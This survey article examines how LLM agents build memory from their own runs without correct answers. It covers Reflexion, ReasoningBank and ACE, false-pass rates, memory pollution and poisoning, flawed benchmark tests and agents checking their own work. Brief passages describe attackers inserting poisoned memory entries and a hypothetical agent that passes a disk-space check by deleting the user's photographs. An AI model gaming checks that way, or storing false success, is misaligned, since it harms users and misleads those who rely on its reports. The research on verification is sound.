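# Self-generated feedback and memory errors in LLM agents that learn without correct answers

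## How an agent learns from its own runs

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that can use tools. Software lets the model run code, open web pages or call other programs, and returns the result of each step so the model can choose the next one. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally don't change during use. An agent that works out where to find an online shop's refund form on Monday will have to work it out again on Tuesday unless a record is kept outside the model.

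Since about 2023 researchers have built agents that keep this record themselves. After a task the agent writes what happened in a memory store, and before later tasks it reads whatever parts look relevant. Learning this way needs no retraining, works with commercial models whose weights the user cannot change, and leaves notes that a person can read. But an agent can only draw the right lesson from an old attempt if it knows whether the attempt succeeded, and outside a benchmark there is usually nobody to tell it. It has to rely on weaker evidence, and when that evidence is misleading, the agent records the mistake in its notes.

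### The loop

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, describe the setting that most of this research shares. The agent receives tasks one at a time. Its complete attempt at a task, including its actions, observations and result, is called an episode (many papers say trajectory). Each episode ends with a signal about how it went, which Ye and colleagues write as a reward between 0 and 1. A memory-construction step, usually another call to a language model with different instructions, then turns the episode into text and adds it to the memory store.

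When the next task arrives, the software adds stored text to the model's instructions. One simple method is to add every entry. Another is to add only the few entries closest in meaning to the new task. To find them, the software converts the task and the entries into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the meanings are similar. The agent then attempts the task, and the cycle repeats.

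An entry may be the raw record of an episode or a lesson, such as a rule, summary, strategy or skill, that the model infers from episodes. Only memory carried across episodes can teach an agent anything lasting, so memory used within a single episode is not part of this loop. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that plans a trip for a woman called Alice. The agent uses memory within one episode when it schedules her sightseeing around the flight it booked two steps earlier. It uses memory across episodes when it suggests a film at nine in the evening because it learned from earlier recommendations that she has finished work by then.

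The signal matters more in this loop than in a one-off evaluation. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that a stored verdict works like a reward in reinforcement learning. The model's weights don't change, but the verdict influences which past episodes the agent relies on and imitates, so different verdicts lead it to behave differently.

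### What the signal can be

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instruct their system with the example of an agent that has to count the playlists in a Spotify account. Spotify returns the list a page at a time. The agent's code stops after ten pages, although there are more, so the agent counts 10 playlists instead of 23.

The figure 23 is a ground-truth label, meaning a correct answer or verdict that does not come from the agent or a proxy. Benchmarks have these labels because people prepared them. An execution signal is feedback from running something, such as a test result, a tool error or a changed state in the environment. Here the code ran without error, which is a genuine but misleading execution signal. A self-grade is a verdict on the episode by the agent or by the same model acting as judge. A model that rereads the code might detect that the loop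 stops at ten, or it might just as easily judge the code tidy and the answer plausible.

A test can produce an execution signal with or without ground truth. If the benchmark's makers wrote the expected answer, such as 23, into the test, its result gives the agent feedback based on ground truth. A test that the agent writes also produces an execution signal, but it can only check the task as the agent understood it.

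### Reflexion, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the loop, in which the agent retries the same task instead of moving on to new ones. An Actor makes an attempt, an Evaluator scores it, and a Self-Reflection model writes a short text on what went wrong. The agent takes its last one to three reflections into the next attempt.

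Their worked example comes from AlfWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, where the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first try, it picks up a mug from desk 1, where there is also a lamp, then goes to desk 2 and twice tries to use a lamp that is not there. In its reflection, it records that the lamp was on desk 1 and resolves to look for the lamp before the mug next time. On the second try, it goes to desk 1, takes the mug and switches on the lamp, which completes the task. The reflection helped by recording the lamp's location, but it was partly wrong, since the agent succeeded while still taking the mug first, and its diagnosis had no visible effect.

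The signal in Reflexion varied with the task. For question answering, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent had ground truth between attempts. In AlfWorld, they used either a model's verdict or a crude rule that prompted a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the agent wrote its own tests.

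*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) carries notes, called a cheatsheet, from one question to the next. A generator answers each question using the cheatsheet, and a curator then revises it, keeping what looks correct and general and removing what looks faulty. In the experiments, both are the same model with different instructions. In a variant with retrieval, the system fetches the three most similar earlier questions, along with the model's own answers to them, and revises the cheatsheet before it answers. In both versions, the curator has to judge the solutions without being given the correct answers.

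This can work very well. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers into an expression worth 24, GPT-4o came up with a short Python program that tries the combinations. The curator saved the program, and accuracy rose from 10% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code, and its accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%. The puzzle suits a system without labels because anyone with a calculator can check an answer. Suzgun and colleagues warn that faulty heuristics in memory can be "equally amplified". They found that GPT-4o-mini, which solved too few of the hard problems to begin with, ended up with a memory of flawed or incomplete strategies.

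*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies instead of solutions. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a body that sets out the reasoning. After an episode, a language model reads the task and the attempt and labels the attempt a success or a failure, without a reference answer. This label determines whether the system extracts strategies to follow or warnings from the episode. The system then simply adds the new items to its store. On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with no memory, 46.5% when it learned only from attempts judged successful, and 49.7% when it also learned from those judged failures.

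### Agentic Context Engineering, step by step

The playlist example comes from the instructions for Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which builds on Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE replaces the single running text with a playbook of separate entries. Each entry holds one small item, such as a strategy, a code snippet or a known pitfall, along with an identifier and two counters for how many times the system marked it helpful and harmful. ACE divides the work among three roles. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three so that the playbook would not contain knowledge from a stronger model.

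The process starts with the Generator, which receives the task and the playbook and makes an attempt. In the financial tasks, it also lists the identifiers of the playbook entries it found relevant, so the answer can be traced back to that advice.

The Reflector then reads the attempt along with any available feedback, which may include the code's output, a test report, and the correct solution if the experimenters supply one. It writes down what went wrong, why, what the agent should have done, and one insight to keep. In the playlist example, the insight is to keep requesting pages until the service returns an empty one. The Reflector also tags the entries as helpful, harmful or neutral, and it may refine its analysis over up to five rounds.

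The Curator compares the insight with the existing playbook and proposes only what is missing. In the prompts that Zhang and colleagues published, it can only add entries. Code, rather than a model, gives each new entry an identifier and merges it into the playbook. A separate step compares entries by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook exceeds the model's context window. Because each update is small, the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole playbook.

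The counters are probably a safeguard when the feedback is good. An entry is "helpful" if it helped the Generator towards the correct answer, but the Reflector can judge which answers were correct only as well as its feedback signal allows. If it mistakes a failed episode for a successful one, the entry that misled the agent may well be counted as helpful.

ACE runs in two modes. In offline mode, the agent works through a set of training tasks up to five times, then attempts new tasks with the finished playbook. In online mode, it answers the test tasks in sequence using the current playbook, which it updates after each one. Online mode is closer to deployment, where the agent has to learn while it works. In either mode, the Reflector can work with or without correct answers. Without them, ACE still improved performance on tasks in a simulated world of apps, but in online mode it did worse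 than the unaided model on one financial task.

### Pollution and poisoning

Zhang and colleagues describe the playbook in such cases as polluted by misleading signals. Memory pollution is the build-up of wrong or misleading entries through the agent's own updates, whereas memory poisoning happens when an attacker deliberately inserts harmful entries. Asadolahi and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the first kind of corruption endogenous because the agent records its own wrong experience and scores it too highly.

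The distinction matters in practice because a defender can look for poisoned entries by checking who wrote each one and whether they were authorized to. A polluted entry passes both checks, since the agent wrote it in the usual format after a real task, and it may carry a good grade. Its flaw is that the agent failed the task and did not notice.

### How many wrong entries get through

Two probabilities describe how well a signal filters episodes. The false-pass rate, ℓ, is the probability that the signal marks a wrong episode as right; Asadolahi and colleagues call it leniency. The true-pass rate, s, also called sensitivity, is the probability that the signal marks a right episode as right.

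Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes, gets 68 right and 32 wrong, and stores as successes only those that its signal passes. If the signal passes 90% of the right episodes (s = 0.90) and 76% of the wrong ones (ℓ = 0.76), the agent stores about 61 right episodes and 24 wrong ones, so about 28% of the 85 stored successes are wrong. If ℓ drops to 0.10 and nothing else changes, the agent stores only about 3 wrong episodes, and the wrong share falls to about 5%.

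In general, if e is the agent's error rate,

wrong share = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The numerator counts wrong episodes that pass, and the denominator counts all episodes that pass. Before filtering, the odds of wrong to right are e to 1 − e. The filter multiplies these odds by ℓ/s, so it helps only if s exceeds ℓ. If the two are equal, filtering is no better than picking episodes at random, however many it rejects. If ℓ is larger, the store contains a higher proportion of wrong episodes than the agent's unfiltered record.

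| Signal (100 episodes, 32 wrong) | s | ℓ | Right stored | Wrong stored | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68 | 32 | 32% |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.76 | 61 | 24 | 28% |
| Strict on wrong episodes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 61 | 3 | 5% |
| Equally fallible both ways | 0.70 | 0.30 | 48 | 10 | 17% |
| Favours wrong episodes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 41 | 26 | 39% |

Accuracy alone does not determine what share of the stored episodes are wrong. The lenient signal gives the correct verdict in about 69 of the 100 cases and the equally fallible one in 70, yet the lenient signal leaves a much larger share of errors in the store, though it also keeps more of the good episodes. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the true labels 72.7% of the time on the WebArena shopping tasks. When they simulated judges of between 70% and 90% accuracy, the agent's success rate hardly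 changed. This is encouraging, but they simulated the noise by flipping true labels at random, so a 70% judge had s = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.30. Their simulation did not cover a judge of similar accuracy that accepts most wrong episodes.

The wrong share is also easy to mistake for ℓ. Shinn and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 16.3% for self-written tests on MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and 1.4% on a similar set called HumanEval. These figures are wrong shares because they give the proportion of passing solutions that were wrong, whereas ℓ is the proportion of wrong solutions that passed.

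Rejected episodes also matter when an agent learns from failures. In the lenient example, the signal rejects about 15 episodes, about 7 of which were right. An agent that stores only successes loses those 7, while ReasoningBank's design would turn them into warnings against methods that worked.

The formula counts episodes rather than lessons, and an agent can draw a wrong lesson from a correctly judged episode. Ye and colleagues gave their agents the true reward because they found a model judge's verdicts too noisy, but the agents still wrote memories that recommended programming interfaces in an environment where they could only use a browser. The formula also covers only a single pass, with e fixed at 0.32. Once the agent starts reading its own entries, e can change, and the share of wrong entries can grow as the agent reuses them.

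## The same agent with and without correct answers

Zhang and colleagues ran Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) on the same tasks twice, once giving the Reflector the ground-truth labels and once withholding them. The difference between the two scores shows how much correct answers help an agent that keeps notes. They made the same comparison for Dynamic Cheatsheet on the two financial tasks. All runs used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the base model.

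In AppWorld, the simulated world of apps, the agent writes code to operate email, music and payment services. Its score averages the percentage of single tasks it completes and the percentage of scenarios in which it completes every related task, with each percentage measured on a normal and a harder set. In FiNER, the model tags items in company filings with one of 139 categories. In Formula, it takes values from filings and calculates an answer. An answer to either financial task counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

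| Task and mode | No memory | ACE, labels | ACE, no labels | Dynamic Cheatsheet, labels | Dynamic Cheatsheet, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, offline | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | – | – |
| AppWorld, online | 42.4 | – | 56.1 | – | 51.9 |
| FiNER, offline | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | – | – |
| FiNER, online | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| Formula, offline | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | – | – |
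| Formula, online | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 |

Online scores include the first test questions, which the agent answers with an almost empty playbook, so they are not directly comparable with offline scores. Zhang and colleagues' headline online score for AppWorld is 59.5, but that agent started with a playbook it had built offline. The score was 56.1 when the agent started without one.

### Why code helps and tagging does not

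On AppWorld, ACE beats the baseline by 17.0 points when it has labels and by 14.8 points, or 87% as much, when it doesn't. Most of the loss is on the harder set, where the share of completed scenarios falls from 39.6% to 35.2% without labels. On the normal set, that share is 64.3% either way.

Running code gives the agent reliable information about individual steps, even when it fails the task. A call with the wrong argument produces an error, and a successful call reveals the format of the data. For example, one entry in the published playbook advises trying a phone number as the username when logging in with an email address fails. The agent can learn this from a refused login followed by an accepted one. Labels are more useful for mistakes that raise no error, such as the playlist count that stopped after ten pages.

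The AppWorld result is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the Reflector saw the benchmark's own test reports in the runs without labels. Its instructions have a space for the correct code and another for the test report, which in the playlist example gives the expected answer of 23. If the Reflector still received these reports, it had ground truth, and 57.2 overstates what the agent learned from running code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to signals such as "code execution success or failure", which would be weaker evidence than a test report.

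Without labels, the offline gain on FiNER shrinks from 7.6 points to 0.4, and the online agent scores 3.4 points below the model with no memory. A wrong tag produces no error message, and the Reflector is the same model as the agent. If the model confuses two of the 139 categories, the Reflector is likely to confuse them too, and may turn the mistake into a rule. Dynamic Cheatsheet without labels also scores below the no-memory baseline, by 2.4 points on FiNER and 5.0 on Formula.

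### The reversed result on Formula

On Formula, online ACE scored 78.5 without labels and 76.5 with them, as if correct answers had made the agent worse.

It is unclear what feedback the agent had. Zhang and colleagues mention "formula correctness" as an example of rich feedback, but they do not explain how the Reflector could establish it without the answer. Even without the answer, the Reflector can check which values the agent took from the filing, redo the arithmetic and notice a ratio that is a thousand times too large. With a tag, there is much less to recompute. This may be why ACE kept 15.5 of its 18.0 points of offline gain on Formula, although nobody tested that explanation. Dynamic Cheatsheet's score fell on the same questions, so a method also has to use the evidence. ACE's separate reflection step may have helped it do so.

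The reversal is probably noise. Zhang and colleagues report one score per condition, with no repeated runs or error bars, and they used a single shuffled order of test questions for every method. All the Formula scores are multiples of half a point, which is what a 200-question test would produce. On a test of that size, two points is four questions, and each score has a standard error of about three points. Scores were higher with labels in all six other comparisons in the table.

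### How much results vary between runs

Ye and colleagues measured this kind of noise by running each experiment three times, building a new memory each time. They tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores short step-by-step procedures from successful episodes. The tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena (where the agent must also interpret images) and SCUBA (which covers work in customer-management software). GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and wrote the memories, and it received the true reward when writing them.

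The agent's best and worst runs on WebArena's GitLab tasks differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across the two methods and twelve groups of tasks, the spread between runs grew in 17 of 24 cases. The pattern was weaker with other models. On WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 comparisons using GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

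A chance success can have a lasting effect if the agent stores it in memory. On WebArena's map tasks, the route planner sometimes failed to load, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula and estimated the driving time from that. The benchmark occasionally accepted the answer, and the agent stored the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved the method later.

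The average gains were small, even with true rewards. On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% with no memory to 56.3%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). With six runs instead of three, the gain was about the same and still not significant (p = 0.07). Agent Workflow Memory scored 54.1%, slightly below the baseline.

### Task order and unclear tasks

The small gain from ReasoningBank also depended on the order of the tasks. WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard, so an agent meets many tasks it can solve while its memory is still small. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks into two new orders, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, on average about 4.5 points below the agent with no memory. Agent Workflow Memory did about as badly. But on VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank stayed slightly above the baseline in both shuffled orders. These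 comparisons assume that task order doesn't affect the score of an agent without memory, which may not be exactly true on websites that earlier tasks can change.

Ye and colleagues read a sample of the memories and traced part of the problem to underspecification: the memory writer lacked information about what the task or environment required. In one benchmark task, a user who grinds their teeth asks to be shown something that could help. To pass, the agent had to find a mouth guard in an online shop, but it gave medical advice instead and stored a lesson about asking patients for more details. The agent received a correct verdict but no information about what the user had wanted.

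In another case, the scoring program's verdict was itself wrong. The agent correctly found that a user had spent nothing on a certain date and answered "$0.00". The program compared the answer with "0" and rejected it. The agent then stored advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer the scoring rubric, reports of failed clicks and clearer instructions about what the browser allowed. ReasoningBank improved by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other. They calculated that this recovered 31% of the loss, but the agent still did worse than with no memory.

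ACE's gain of 14.8 points on AppWorld is larger than any gap between runs in Ye and colleagues' main experiments, where the widest was 10.4 points on a group of only 48 tasks. The gain is therefore unlikely to be chance alone, although a different order of tasks might change it. The 2.2-point difference between ACE with and without labels could easily be chance. On FiNER, one more run might move ACE's online score without labels back above the baseline. But removing the labels lowered ACE's score by 7.2 points offline and 9.4 online, and Dynamic Cheatsheet's by 5.9, and drops in all three comparisons are harder to dismiss as chance.

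### Trying again without a memory

Learning from experience also takes extra computation, which an agent could spend on more attempts instead. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent without memory attempt each task on four WebArena sites eight times. It succeeded in 64.3% of attempts but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once. They argue that a self-improving agent should have to beat simple retries under the same feedback and definition of success.

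If every task had a 64.3% chance of success on each independent attempt, eight attempts would solve more than 99.9% of them. The actual figure is much lower because the agent fails some tasks every time. Retries help with tasks that the agent solves on some attempts but not others. Ye and colleagues found a similar group of tasks with GPT-5-mini, which solved 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once in three attempts but only 43.3% all three times.

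An agent without labels cannot reach 73.6% just by making eight attempts, because someone has to recognise which attempt worked. The comparison is most relevant to methods such as Reflexion, which retry the same task and, in the question-answering experiments, use the correct answer between attempts. It does not explain ACE's scores, because ACE gets only one attempt at each test task.

Song and colleagues also found that memory does not always help, even with access to correct answers. They gave Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank the official outcomes and reference answers while they built their memories. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent scored 64.2% on five WebArena sites without memory, 64.0% with Agent Workflow Memory and 64.4% with ReasoningBank. It scored 72.9% with Hippo, their own method, which compares eight attempts at a task before storing a lesson. Hippo also had access to the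 official outcomes, so the difference lies in how the methods used them.

### A search agent that improved without labels

Frisk and Hansson (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Self-Improving LLM Contexts for Agentic AI*, their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. They adapted ACE to an agent that searches the data of Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, and used GPT-5.4-mini for every role. The model started with little knowledge of the company's proprietary query language, which left the agent much room to improve.

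The agent began with an empty skill file, a document of instructions that ACE fills in. It worked through 200 training questions once and then answered 60 new ones. Frisk and Hansson also used harder investigation puzzles called capture-the-flag tasks, 69 for training and 20 for evaluation.

They tried several kinds of Reflector. One kind had the same search tools as the agent, so it could try a different query or check a claim before writing its reflection. They trained this version once with correct answers and once with neither the answers nor any verdict on whether the agent had succeeded.

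| Skill file | Search questions | Capture-the-flag |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 73.7% | 32.0% |
| Written by experts | 79.0% | 34.0% |
| Standard Reflector, labels | 82.3% | 37.2% |
| Reflector with documentation, labels | 84.0% | 41.8% |
| Reflector with tools, labels | 86.3% | 38.0% |
| Reflector with tools, no labels | 88.8% | 38.5% |

The agent trained without labels beat the expert-written file on both sets. Its lead over the version trained with labels is less certain, with a one-sided p-value of 0.066 on the search questions. The test also accounts only for variation between repeated attempts with finished skill files, not for variation between learning runs, which Ye and colleagues found can be large.

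Frisk and Hansson suggest that the records of the agent's attempts, including failed queries and other missteps, taught it more than the answers did. This fits the AppWorld result, where the agent could also learn from individual steps. Labels also caused a problem when Frisk and Hansson tried several rounds of reflection. The Reflector copied the correct answer into its advice and the agent repeated it, so the extra rounds did not improve the lessons. However, checking by search doubled the average time per training step, from 28 seconds with the standard Reflector to 56 seconds with the tool-using Reflector and no labels.

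Frisk and Hansson used a language model to judge whether answers were correct, but did not measure its accuracy. They had no separate test set, so they may have tuned the system to the questions they used for evaluation. The training and evaluation search questions also came from the same seven categories. They removed the labels only for the Reflector with tools, so the experiment cannot show whether the tools made up for the missing labels.

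The two sets of questions also differ in how easily a Reflector can check an answer. For a search question, the agent only had to find information about the right event, while a capture-the-flag task required a specific fact. Frisk and Hansson think the Reflector rarely found that fact itself, so its searches may have added more noise than useful information. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the best skill file came from a Reflector that had the query language's documentation and the correct answers.

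## What tests, tool errors and outcomes can show

Agents without labels did best where they could check something, by running code on AppWorld or by searching again in Frisk and Hansson's experiment. Such checks differ greatly in what they establish, and the same check can be strong evidence when it fails but weak evidence when it passes, or the reverse. These differences matter for a memory system that stores strategies after a pass and warnings after a failure.

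### Crashes, type errors and timeouts

A crash is good evidence that something went wrong. If a Python program stops with a type error, it tried an operation on a value of the wrong kind, and nothing after that line ran. The error message gives the line where the program stopped, although the mistake may be much earlier. A timeout is weaker evidence, because the cause may be an endless loop, a busy computer or a time limit that was too short.

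A run without a crash shows very little. The playlist code from ACE's instructions ran without errors but counted 10 playlists instead of 23. The presence or absence of errors also revealed little in the 3,000 recorded runs that Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Six models produced these runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue's description and the project's code, and the benchmark runs hidden tests on the agent's changes.

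Most of the models also wrote their own test files. Chen and colleagues measured how often commands that ran these files ended with a non-zero exit code, which signals that a program failed. The average was 21.3% on issues the agents failed to solve and 19.8% on issues they solved, a difference that chance could explain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was lower on unsolved issues (10.6%) than on solved ones (12.1%). Grading runs by their number of errors would therefore have given a memory system almost no information about which runs had succeeded.

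Errors are a normal part of programming. For example, a careful agent may write a test that reproduces a bug and watch it fail before repairing the code. A wrong result, a missing package or another command on the same line can all produce a failing exit code. When an agent joins commands with semicolons, the shell returns only the last command's exit code, so a failed compilation followed by a successful file listing looks like a success.

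### Tests that come with the task

When code passes a test that other people wrote, it gave the expected result in the cases they thought of. A failure means that the code and the test don't match, and the error may be in the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how often this happens on hard tasks. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. This rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI reviewed only those that o3 had trouble solving. But even if all the others are sound, about 16% of the benchmark is faulty.

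In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail missing from the description. One task is to make a diagram tool display Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the project's developers chose, so a working solution with a differently named function fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described. The description of a task for the mathematics library SymPy mentions one missing root of an equation, but the developers had fixed three problems together and their tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

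An agent that learns from such a verdict may store a warning against a method that worked. The risk is somewhat smaller in deployment, because the agent can usually read the project's tests and see which names they require. But the underlying problem remains, because developers write most of these tests to confirm one particular change, not to accept every other correct solution.

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later examined it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

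This second audit also found tests that were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted reviewers in 4.1%. The earlier audit was unlikely to find many such cases because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. Lenient tests raise the false-pass rate and put bad episodes in the store with nothing to mark them as bad, whereas overly strict tests lower the true-pass rate, so the agent loses good episodes.

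### Tests that the agent writes

Reflexion's error rates for self-written tests, 16.3% on MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval, cover only the solutions that passed those tests. Reflexion also reports that 40% of the solutions that failed their tests on HumanEval were correct. On MBPP 59% were correct, so a failure there was more likely to be caused by a faulty test than by faulty code.

Shinn and colleagues considered it less harmful for a test to fail correct code than to pass incorrect code. After a false failure, an agent can recheck the test, find that it is wrong and keep its code, whereas a false pass ends the attempt. That is reasonable for an agent retrying one task, but less so for an agent that saves a lesson after every failure, because it would save warnings against correct code.

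These figures also permit a rough estimate of the false-pass rate, if they describe the final solutions. On MBPP 77.1% of those were right. Let p be the share of solutions that passed their tests:

0.771 = 0.837p + 0.59(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.73. Wrong solutions that passed the tests then make up 0.73 × 0.163, or about 12%, of all solutions. Since 22.9% of all solutions were wrong, about half of the wrong ones passed, compared with roughly 13% on HumanEval. The two sets of exercises look similar, and the same model, GPT-4, wrote the code and the tests for both.

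Those exercises date from 2021 and ask for single functions. *REAgent* (2026) tests a system that resolves issues in whole projects, and checks the system's tests against the developers' own fix. A test counts as correct if it reproduces the bug before the fix and passes afterwards, and if the accompanying regression tests, which check that other features still work, pass both times. When a model wrote tests without further guidance, 13.0% met this standard. REAgent's procedure raised the average to between 23.4% and 46.4%. An incorrect test may have missed the bug or rejected the right fix, and the overall figure does not show how many did each.

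Poor tests can still help an agent while it works. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, Reflexion solved 68% using reflections and tests it wrote itself. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests, it solved 52%, less than the 60% that GPT-4 solved in a single attempt. Without tests, the agent could not tell when it was finished and damaged code that was already correct.

Many files that agents call tests contain few checks. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on average about 5 assertions and 20 informative print statements for each issue it solved. An assertion stops the program if a condition is false, whereas a print statement only displays a value, and the model has to decide whether it is right. The four other models also wrote more print statements than assertions. Much of the apparent execution feedback in these logs is therefore the model's own judgment of the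 program's output.

Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models. GPT-5.2 had rarely written test files. When asked to write them, it solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, so its total stayed at 359. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 13 and 9 fewer issues, respectively, when told not to write test files. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the uncertainty range for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run existing tests or quick checks on the command line. The experiment measured whether writing tests improves the work, so it doesn't show how well the tests detect bad work.

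### Tool errors and their causes

A tool error usually shows that a call did not do what the agent wanted, but the cause matters more for the memory than the error itself. Web services have standard codes for common causes: 400 for a malformed request, 401 or 403 for a problem with credentials or permission, 429 for too many requests and 503 for an unavailable service. Only from a malformed request can the agent learn something about using the tool that will probably last. A missing permission concerns one account, and an outage may end within minutes.

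Error codes sometimes misstate the reason for a failure. GitHub, for example, returns "not found" when someone without access requests a private repository, so that strangers cannot learn that it exists. An agent that takes the code literally will record that the repository is missing.

An error message can also name a component that isn't at fault. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script to wait for a database to start. When the agent tries the script with an address that includes a port number, it gets an error that the database "db:5432" does not exist. The database is fine, but the script has split the address in the wrong place and used the host and port as the database's name. The agent finds the cause and replaces its parser, but from the message alone it could have drawn the false lesson that the database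 was missing.

Suppose a calendar service is down for a few minutes on Monday. The agent tries three times, gives up, and stores the note "the calendar tool does not work, so ask the user for dates". The service is back on Tuesday, but the agent reads the note and asks the user. The task succeeds, so the memory system counts the note as helpful. Bad advice to avoid something can last indefinitely, because an agent that follows it never makes the call that would prove it wrong, whereas bad advice to do something tends to produce failures sooner or later.

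Something similar happened in Ye and colleagues' map tasks, where a temporary failure of the route planner left a lasting workaround in memory.

When a tool call fails, an agent can easily narrow down the cause by repeating a simple request that worked recently. If that request now fails too, the problem is probably with the service or the credentials, and the agent has learned nothing about whether its original arguments were correct. A note about an outage should include the date and the exact error, and should expire unless the error returns in later sessions.

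When a tool call that changes something times out, the change may still have taken effect. If a payment goes through but the reply never arrives, an agent that stores "payment failed" has recorded something false, and one that tries again may pay twice. The agent has to check the account before recording a failure or retrying.

### Calls that fail without an error

Reflexion's mug example contains a failure of this kind that the agent never diagnosed. The agent tried to go to desk 1, where it was already standing, and the simulation replied "Nothing happens". It then walked away from the lamp it needed and went to desk 2, where it tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. This was a different mistake, but the simulation gave the same reply, and the agent's reflection mentioned neither reply.

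Other silent failures look like ordinary results. A search can return an empty list because the agent misspelled a filter, or because its session has expired and it can see only public records. The agent then stores the lesson "this customer has no orders" because the call appeared to work. A service may also ignore a setting it does not recognise and return everything, or return only the first page of a list.

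Here too, the agent can try a case with a known answer. If it uses the same filter to search for an order known to exist and gets an empty list, the filter is wrong. The agent should at least not store an empty result as a fact until a query of the same form has returned something.

### Confirmation messages and the final state

An agent that asks an online shop for a refund may see the message "Your request has been submitted". This shows that the shop received a form, but not that the form names the right order and amount or that the money will arrive. The agent learns more by opening the order afterwards and reading its status, preferably in a new session so that it does not see an old copy of the page.

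TerminalBench, the benchmark that Luo and colleagues used, evaluates a task by examining the environment after the agent has finished, and ignores the agent's closing message. Such a check detects only what its conditions cover. If the task is to free ten gigabytes of disk space and the check measures only free space, an agent can pass by deleting the user's photographs. The check should therefore also confirm that whatever ought to stay the same has not changed, as regression tests do for code.

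A single verdict also hides partial success. If an agent books the right flight but the wrong hotel, the trip fails, and a memory writer that receives only "failure" may warn against the steps that booked the flight. The agent can also make the opposite mistake, passing the whole trip after checking only that the flight is correct. Checking each requirement separately avoids both mistakes with little extra work, provided that somebody has listed the requirements.

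### How well terminal agents check their own work

Luo and colleagues measured how well agents check their own work when they have a real environment to inspect. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, in which an agent works through a command line. One task is to complete a mathematical proof and compile it. The basic instructions did not tell the agent to verify its work.

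For each run, Luo and colleagues needed to know what the agent's check had found and whether the solution was right at that moment. Three language models read the record of the run, without the official result, and marked the earliest point where the agent had a complete solution. They also classified the first round of checks after that point. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official evaluator there. The replay gave a valid result in 98% of cases.

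| | Qwen3.5-9B | Opus-4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution right | 12.0% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 31.9% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 69.8% | 57.8% | 49.6% | 61.4% |
| Right solutions that passed the check | 92.6% | 89.8% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 29.8% | 67.3% | 64.2% | 51.5% |
| Solutions with an exposed error that were wrong | 98.7% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 92.7% |
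| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 23.7% | 71.2% | 75.5% | 49.4% |
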